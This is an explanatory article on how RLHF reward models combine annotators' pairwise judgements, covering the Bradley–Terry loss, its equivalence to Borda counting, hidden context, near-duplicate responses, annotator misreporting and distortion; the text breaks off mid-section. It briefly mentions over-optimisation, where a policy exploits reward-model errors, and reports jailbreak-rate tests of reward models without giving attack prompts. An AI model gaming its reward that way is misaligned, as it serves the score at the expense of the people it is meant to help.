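# How a reward model turns many human preference judgements into one picture of what people want

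## How does a reward model learn from people's choices?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Developers fit it to records of which of two responses a person preferred, then use it to score responses that nobody has judged. Its main use is training AI assistants. A language model may write several hundred thousand responses during training, far too many for people to read and compare, so the reward model scores them instead. The whole procedure, from collecting judgements to training the assistant on the rewards, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

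Choices are a practical starting point because most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, even though few could write down a formula for clarity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one that showed better behaviour, and a network fitted to their choices supplied the agent's reward. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

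*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the move to language models back to a 2019 experiment in which people picked the best of four completions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) switched to pairs and to a single task, summarising Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to a wide range of requests from users of OpenAI's test interface, producing InstructGPT. Annotators (the people whose judgements serve as data) preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Although those systems are long out of date, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) still describes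 the reward-modelling step as standard, with the same formula at its centre.

### From a choice to a training example

Suppose a prompt asks how to get a wine stain out of a cotton shirt. Response A gives four short steps. Response B gives the same steps after two paragraphs on the chemistry of tannins. An annotator reads both and picks A. The resulting training example consists of the prompt, the preferred response, and the rejected response. It normally doesn't include who the annotator was or why they preferred A, whether for its brevity or because of a slip in B's third step.

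Developers often collect more than this and then discard part of it. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and dropped ties. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even these lay more than two points apart. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that most developers end up with only a winner and a loser, whatever scale they began with. So a lot of information about how strongly people felt, and where they disagreed, can be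 lost before fitting starts.

### The network and the formula

A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of the text so far into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer starts from random numbers, while the rest of the network starts with what the base model learned about language in pretraining. The reward model can be smaller than the assistant it helps to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train assistants with up to 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

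What connects the output to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

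Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For a single triple with preferred response w and rejected response l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Say the network currently gives the preferred response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.9. The formula then puts the probability of the annotator's actual choice at only 38%, and the loss is 0.97. One training step raises the first reward and lowers the second, with a force equal to the probability the model had assigned to the wrong outcome, here 0.62. Had the preferred response already led by 3, the force would have been about 0.05. Training effort therefore goes mostly to choices that the current rewards predict badly.

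Annotators choose between responses but don't score them. Training fits one set of weights to all their choices, and the network learns to assign each response a numerical reward. Adjusting the weights to fit the choice about the wine stain also changes the rewards of other responses that the network represents in a similar way, so thousands of separate choices shape a single function.

Now let many annotators judge the same pair, and let 75% prefer A. Write d for the difference in reward. The average loss is

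$$L(d) = -0.75 \log \sigma(d) - 0.25 \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.75. The slope is zero where σ(d) = 0.75, that is, at d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. At that point the loss is 0.56. With no difference at all it would be 0.69, and with a confident lead of 3 it would be 0.80, worse than a coin toss, because one annotator in four keeps contradicting the prediction. The dissenting quarter holds the gap at 1.10.

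If everybody prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so only the limits of the network and the length of training stop the gap from growing. Christiano and colleagues handled this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

### Only differences within a prompt count

If we add 100 to the reward of every response to the wine-stain prompt, A still leads B by 1.10, the predicted probability is still 75%, and the loss is the same. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the formula only compares responses to the same prompt. So a reward of 4 for a poem and 2 for a bug fix does not mean the poem is the better piece of work. Ouyang and colleagues shift all rewards by a single constant so that answers written by their annotators average zero, but the rewards for each prompt could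 still be shifted by a different amount without changing the loss.

In practice, a trained network's rewards can be more consistent across prompts than this argument requires. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 4,000 prompts, 32 times each, and tried to predict the average reward from the prompt alone. With one of their reward models, a simple linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variation on held-out prompts, depending on which language model had written the answers. This would have been impossible if the constants varied freely from prompt to prompt. They speculate that a network trained on many prompts with few responses each may settle on a common scale because that helps it to generalise. The loss doesn't guarantee such a scale, so comparing rewards across prompts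 is still risky.

### From reward to assistant

In the usual RLHF pipeline, the developer first trains the base model to imitate good answers written by people. This produces the starting version of the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. The developer then trains the reward model. In the last stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

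Raising the reward alone would be risky, because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains. When reward keeps rising while real quality falls, the term is over-optimisation. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

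The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how much more probable the new policy makes its own responses than the starting policy did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises this difference. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

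This objective has an exact solution. Halpern and colleagues give it in a form equivalent to the following, with the β above as the price of movement:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt makes no difference here either, so the ambiguity described in the last section does no harm at this stage. The size of the gap between two rewards matters a great deal. For the pair that split annotators 75 to 25, the best policy triples the odds of A relative to B when β is 1, and multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, when β is 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. A finite training run may not get near this optimum, but it pushes in that direction, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a modest majority among annotators can become near-certainty in the assistant's behaviour.

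Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It rests on reading the solution backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal β log(π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels as soon as one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The developer can put the expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the triples:

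$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO still has an implicit reward, given by how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each response. It therefore also assumes that one function of prompt and response explains everybody's choices.

### Pooling chat, code, safety and writing

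To train a reward model for a general assistant, developers mostly combine comparisons from very different kinds of work into one dataset and use one loss. The InstructGPT data came from about 33,000 training prompts. About 46% asked for a piece of text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, 11% brainstorming and 8% chat. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore encoded a priority that OpenAI did not ultimately consider right. OpenAI accepted this compromise because teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions that it left for later.

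For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave annotators two tasks. In one, they asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse of the pair. The instructions gave little more detail, and annotators interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the two datasets contain 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

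In their experiments, reward models trained mainly on one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness data, for example, gives the better robbery plan a higher score. A single model trained on a mixture handled both sets, and larger models did better and depended less on the exact proportions. Since the triples don't include a label for which rule applies, the network has to infer from the prompt whether people would want help or a polite refusal.

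NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is newer and closer to what people now ask of assistants. It has 40,476 samples: 18,638 general, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 in science and mathematics. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those judging code needed work experience in software engineering and had to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. Those judging other languages had to mark down answers in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts beforehand, so a developer who wants the reward model's score to cover refusals must add comparisons collected from other people under other instructions.

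Developers no longer get all of the reward from preference-trained reward models. Wang and colleagues report that for mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming, developers have turned to rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution. The same developers keep human feedback for work that no program can check, such as the pace or plot of a story, and Lambert makes the same distinction. Wang and colleagues also note that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists to annotate data despite having the strongest models, which they take as a sign that human judgement still had value. Developers can also score open-ended work with written rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade responses. People still have to agree on the criteria, so the problem of combining their views remains. Halpern and colleagues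 make this point about the written "constitutions" that some developers use. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much each kind of reward contributes to training a commercial assistant. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Three extensions and two kinds of error

The comparisons cover only a small part of what the reward model must score. Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model must generalize beyond its data: from judged responses to unjudged ones, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. InstructGPT's data was limited in all three ways. Annotators ranked at most nine responses to a prompt, out of a practically endless number of possible responses. The prompts were over 96% English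 and came largely from people trying out an early version of the system. The annotators were about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues themselves say that the procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of this group and of the researchers instructing them, not to any broader notion of human values.

When the network scores a new prompt or response, it may be able to use similarities between that text and its training examples. It can't do the same for new people, because the reader's identity is not an input. It gives a response the same score whoever reads it, and the developer assumes, without the network having learned it, that the forty contractors' preferences apply to all users.

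A reward model can therefore be wrong about what people want in two ways that call for different remedies. It may combine conflicting judgements badly, or it may extend sound judgements badly to cases nobody judged. With a single, perfectly consistent annotator, only the second could go wrong. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher, and it doesn't separate the two errors. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy. The reward models may still fall short of the best possible accuracy, which depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If just over half of the pairs split annotators evenly and the rest are unanimous, a predictor that always sided with the majority would match individual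 choices about 73% of the time. If every pair splits them roughly 84 to 16, the same predictor would reach about 84%. So the shortfall from faulty extension could be almost nothing or as much as eleven points, and the two published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

More comparisons from the same people on the same sorts of prompts should reduce the second kind of error, but they don't reduce the first. Halpern and colleagues consider the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can be set freely for each response. Even then, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss can only produce one ranking of the responses for everybody. That ranking is the same as the one given by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

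## When people disagree, whose preference does the score express?

This voting rule matters because annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind the published labels in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Under this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators on both sides felt strongly in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers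 who downloaded it saw less disagreement than the annotators had expressed.

Newer measurements on other tasks also show a lot of disagreement. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people read pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one. Any two of them agreed 56.0% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. Full agreement among five people is much harder to reach than agreement between two, so these figures can't be compared directly.

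Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of response pairs that annotators disagreed on by cause, and found that most disagreements came from differences in taste or in how people read the request. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. One prompt asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators split over which of two nonsense recipes was better. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or forgive, contributed to 14% and 24%. The shares overlap because a pair could have several causes. They are also approximate, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes by reading the pairs, and three of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs independently. More data would average out mistakes, but a preference for short answers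 is hard to read as a mistake, and combining it with someone else's preference for long ones means deciding how much each person's taste should count.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the most obvious example. Another is the criterion the annotator applied, when a developer merges helpfulness and harmlessness judgements without recording which is which. The term also covers circumstances, such as the date, and lapses of attention that would lead the same person to choose differently tomorrow.

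They write u(y, z) for the utility of response y in hidden context z, where z might stand for a particular annotator. The comparisons reveal only the probability that y beats another response once z has been averaged out:

$$P(y \succ y') = \Pr_z\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big]$$

with ties counted as half a win. A 60% result could mean that six people in ten always prefer y, or that everybody wavers and chooses y six times in ten. The reward model receives the same training data either way.

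### Why the fit is a Borda count

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of what a Bradley–Terry fit does with such data. They fix a prompt and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. The Borda score of a response is its average chance of beating a response drawn from D:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

With unlimited comparisons and freely chosen rewards, the loss is

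$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y') \log \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

At the minimum, nudging the reward of any single response must leave the loss unchanged to first order. The slope with respect to r(y) is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y')) - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Inside the brackets is the predicted chance that y wins a comparison, minus its actual chance. Setting the slope to zero means that the two must be equal on average, so the fitted rewards r* satisfy

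$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(y'))\big]$$

We write f(t) for the right-hand side with r*(y) replaced by a variable t. Every term in the average rises with t, so f is strictly increasing. Since Borda(y) = f(r*(y)) for every response, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate, but its predictions for particular match-ups may be wrong.

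The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech restated it later. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. It also applies to DPO, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

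### Counting people, without weighing how much they care

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else.

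Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, a small nuisance, while 20% gain 10 because it may decide whether they can afford to go. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But if everyone answers honestly, only 20% of the comparisons favour it, and the fitted reward difference is

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39$$

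Raising the poorer students' gain from 10 to 1,000 would not change this number, because their preferred answer would still win one comparison in five. Training widens the gap, and with a β of 0.1, the ideal policy would cut the odds of including the information by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile, which is the share of candidate responses it beats in each person's ranking, averaged over people. Everybody's scale runs from 0 to 1, however much or little is at stake for them. The score is therefore an average of rankings over whoever supplied the judgements, and doesn't represent the preference of any particular person or of a typical one.

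This flattening can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to extreme utilities could be dangerous, because a few people with very intense preferences could outweigh everyone else. Comparisons alone generally can't show how intense a preference is anyway.

Under some conditions the fit does rank responses by average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the average over everybody plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.2 that the fit's ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and all follow the same distribution, provided that small differences between deviations can occur. Chance then affects every response in the same way, so the higher a response's average, the more likely it is to be preferred to any given rival. Careless clicking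 might come close to meeting these conditions. The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues describe don't, because somebody who dislikes long answers will mark down every long answer, which links the deviations. In the Pell Grant case the deviations don't follow the same distribution, because they are large for one response and zero for the other.

### How a majority winner can lose

With only two responses, the Borda winner is also the majority winner, but adding a third response can make them differ. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. Each entry below is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's.

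| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C by majority, but B has the higher Borda score because all five people prefer it to C. Solving the win-rate equations puts B's reward 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does. These two errors cancel, so B's average predicted win rate matches its true average of 70%.

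Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which, for every pair of responses, the majority prefers the one with the higher average utility. The three responses have average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, but the fitted reward model still ranks the response with 2.8 first. The ranking can therefore be wrong even when the majority and the average agree, which they don't in the Pell Grant example.

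Halpern and colleagues give two readings of this behaviour. The favourable one is that Borda produces a compromise. Two people in five rank A last but nobody ranks B last, and a developer who must serve everyone with one assistant may reasonably prefer the answer that few people object to. The less favourable reading is that Borda favours bland answers. An answer with a distinct voice that some readers love and others hate may lose to one that nobody minds, and an assistant trained on such scores could drift towards inoffensive prose.

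The right reading of the example depends on whether C is a serious alternative. If it is, B's unanimous win over it is good evidence of broad appeal, but if C is there by accident, B leads because C happened to be included.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose C is B with one sentence made clumsier. Without C in the data, A leads B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. When C is added, B beats it easily and now leads A by 0.31, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. At a β of 0.1, the ideal policy would have multiplied the odds of A relative to B by 58, but now it multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 21.

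This reversal depends on everyone noticing the clumsy sentence. If people chose between B and C by tossing a coin, B's Borda score would be 0.45 and A would stay ahead. But copies can change the winner even when people treat them as identical. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X leads with a score of 0.6 to Y's 0.575. If we add a copy of Z that gets the same results against X and Y, X stays at 0.6 but Y rises to 0.633 and takes the lead, because Y beats Z more often than X does and Z now counts twice.

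Language models often produce such copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each worded in many ways. How many versions of an answer end up in the data depends on sampling and filtering at least as much as on what people want. Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates and propose a weighted loss that is. They place the responses in an embedding, a numerical space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight w is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both responses:

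$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y') \log \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$$

The method also adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a solution exists. The fitted rewards then track weighted win rates. In the example with X, Y and Z, the two copies of Z would share the weight that Z had alone, and X would lead again.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this on answers to a single prompt, using language models in place of human annotators. They built two datasets, one with extra near-copies of answers, and trained neural networks on each. The copies changed the standard method's output much more than the weighted method's. With only one prompt and simulated annotators, the experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't show how much near-duplicates distort commercial reward models.

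The guarantee assumes that responses close together in the embedding fare almost equally in comparisons. The clumsy copy of B breaks that assumption because everyone prefers B to it. Even if B and C shared one weight, B would still come out narrowly ahead of A. Someone also has to choose the embedding. Halpern and colleagues observe that this changes the developer's problem from finding duplicates to deciding when two answers count as close.

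### Taking a vote before training

When several people have judged each pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule. Every win probability in the data becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking responses by how many rivals they beat this way is called the Copeland rule. In the example with five voters, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

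Majority voting has the drawback of making a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous choice. For the Pell Grant, it turns 80% against into 100% against, so the gap in reward no longer settles at 1.39.

Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority votes in MultiPref and another on every individual judgement. On pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-vote model gave the preferred response a 79% chance of winning on average, and the individual-judgement model gave it 67%. Training on individual judgements made the model less confident overall, but didn't help it identify which pairs would divide people. To test this, Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap in reward between two responses as a sign of disagreement, and measured how often this picked out a strongly divided pair over one on which people agreed. The two models were right 46% and 44% of the time,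 compared with 50% for guessing.

This is worse than the arithmetic of a single pair would suggest, since there dissenters narrow the gap between the two scores. A likely reason is that a network is trained on only a handful of judgements per pair and must predict from the text alone that people will disagree. It also gives each response just one score, which has to fit all of that response's comparisons.

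*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each annotator's judgements unmerged, so that researchers can at least study where the disagreement comes from. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those judgements will still merge them, but it will rank responses by Borda count (how often annotators prefer each response to the others) instead of Copeland's rule (how many other responses each one beats by majority vote).

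### Helpful and harmless in one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how hidden context affects a trained reward model, using the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Their first attempt didn't really hide the criterion, because the two halves of the dataset contained very different prompts and the network could predict from the prompt which criterion the annotators had used. They therefore picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

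They then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model scored the more helpful response higher in ordinary conversations.

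| Reward model and its training labels | Picks the more helpful response | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean and variance, both kinds | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Mean and variance, both kinds, risk-averse | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical, both kinds | 66.2% | 32.1% |
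| Categorical, both kinds, risk-averse | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was safe but no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. The model trained on both kinds of label did this nearly as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it gave the harmful response the higher score in 47 of the 187 pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this through the Borda count, in which a harmful answer to a harmful request can be so much more "helpful" than a refusal that its wins on helpfulness outweigh its losses on harmlessness.

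The lower rows of the table come from their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the network outputs a spread of possible rewards for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a bell curve. Training minimises

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(w) - \mu(l)}{\sqrt{s(w)^2 + s(l)^2}}\right)$$

where w and l are again the preferred and rejected responses, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The fraction therefore determines how likely a random draw from w's curve is to exceed one from l's. The categorical version spreads probability over ten fixed reward levels instead. In both, the spread is meant to capture conflict between contexts, and it should remain even with unlimited data.

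From these curves Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate an explained-variance measure:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

Variation in reward can be split into a share that comes from differences between responses and a remainder attributed to hidden context, such as which criterion lay behind a label. For the mean-and-variance models, the first share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical models, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the conflict between the two criteria, even though the data did not record which one lay behind each label. The absolute values differ so much between the two versions that only comparisons within one version are meaningful.

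The spread can also be used to score responses cautiously. The risk-averse models in the table score a response by the reward it would exceed 99% of the time, instead of by its mean. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher cautious score, at about −0.2 compared with −1.3. Cautious scoring reduced the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% (25 of 187 pairs), with no change in helpfulness accuracy. All of the gain came from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means.

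Siththaranjan and colleagues compared rankings of ready-made responses but didn't train an assistant against the cautious score. Their method did less well in a later test on ordinary disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the mean-and-variance model with its original loss, it matched annotators' choices only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, against about 66% and 68% for standard reward models. Their own version matched the standard models' accuracy by also using ties and the strength of each preference, and by allowing for people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly. On MultiPref, it picked out the strongly divided pair 61.5% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

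A risk-averse score also favours some people over others, because it gives the most weight to whoever would object most. That makes sense for instructions on robbing a bank, but the same score would leave out Pell Grant information, which some users want and most mildly dislike. The worst-case utility of including that information is −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out.

### Reasons to misreport

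Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest voters, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the example with five voters, B wins although three people like A best. If two of those three claim to prefer C to B, B's share against C drops from 100% to 60% and its Borda score from 0.7 to 0.5. Their favorite, A, then wins with 0.6, even though they lied only about B and C.

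An annotator with a lot at stake may be able to show it only by exaggerating. A low-income student could reject every response that leaves out the Pell Grant, even when the rest of the response is clearly better. That would lower the scores of such responses and give the student back some of the influence lost when every judgement counts equally. A richer student could just as easily reject every response that mentions the grant, and the developer couldn't tell either student from an honest annotator.

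To misreport effectively, people need some idea of which responses are close competitors. A contractor who sees random pairs and has no stake in the outcome lacks that knowledge and has little motive to misreport. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have both. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the incentive exists but don't measure how often people act on it. Rawat describes work on training rules that remove the incentive but somewhat reduce the quality of the resulting assistant. Rawat also describes older payment schemes that reward honest answers to subjective questions when nobody can check them.

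## Do comparisons hold enough information to recover what people want?

Even if every annotator answered honestly and the developer could afford any number of comparisons, the data would still leave out how much each person cares.

Imagine two populations judging the same two responses. In the first, everyone is indifferent and picks at random, so the first response wins 50% of the time. In the second, 40% of people prefer the first response by 6 units of utility and 60% prefer the second by 1.6. If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with personal utilities in place of rewards, people in the smaller group pick the first response 99.8% of the time and people in the larger group pick it 16.8% of the time. Its overall win rate is

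$$0.4\,\sigma(6) + 0.6\,\sigma(-1.6) \approx 0.399 + 0.101 \approx 0.50$$

and a gap of 1.598 instead of 1.6 would make the match almost perfect. A reward model fitted to either population would score the two responses as equals. Yet the average difference in utility is 0 in the first population and 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 1.6 = +1.44 in the second.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. If the smaller group's preference grew from 6 units to 60, the average difference would jump from 1.44 to 23.04, but the win rate would only move from 49.98% to 50.08%, because people who nearly always pick the first response can hardly pick it more often. If the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with its lead in utility, win rates would reveal the average lead exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any other curve, some populations have identical win rates but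 different average utilities, even when there are only two responses.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many answers from one person about the same pair would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant, because the formula links how often a person's answers vary to how strongly they prefer one option. Single answers from many anonymous people don't reveal each person's utilities, because they mix different people's preferences together.

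The problem is worse when people always pick the response they value more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that any learning method that outputs a single utility function will then fail, for some population, to rank the responses by average utility. This holds even if the method has unlimited comparisons of every pair, each judged by a randomly drawn person.

Their Pell Grant example shows why. The information is worth +1.2 on average if the low-income students gain 10 units from it, but −0.6 if they gain only 1. Every user would make the same choices in both cases, so a method that uses only choices must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong in one of them.

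Siththaranjan and colleagues also simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 is worth its own number to every judge. A response at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number to half of the judges and nothing to the other half, so its average value is still its own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at response 0.8. Response 1 has the highest average value, but its Borda count is only 0.55.

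### How much average utility can a method lose?

Missing the best response might not matter much if the chosen one is nearly as good. Social choice theorists measure the shortfall with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. The ideal is 1, and a distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had.

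Gölz and colleagues apply this measure to the training of assistants. They let each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 and assume that everybody chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

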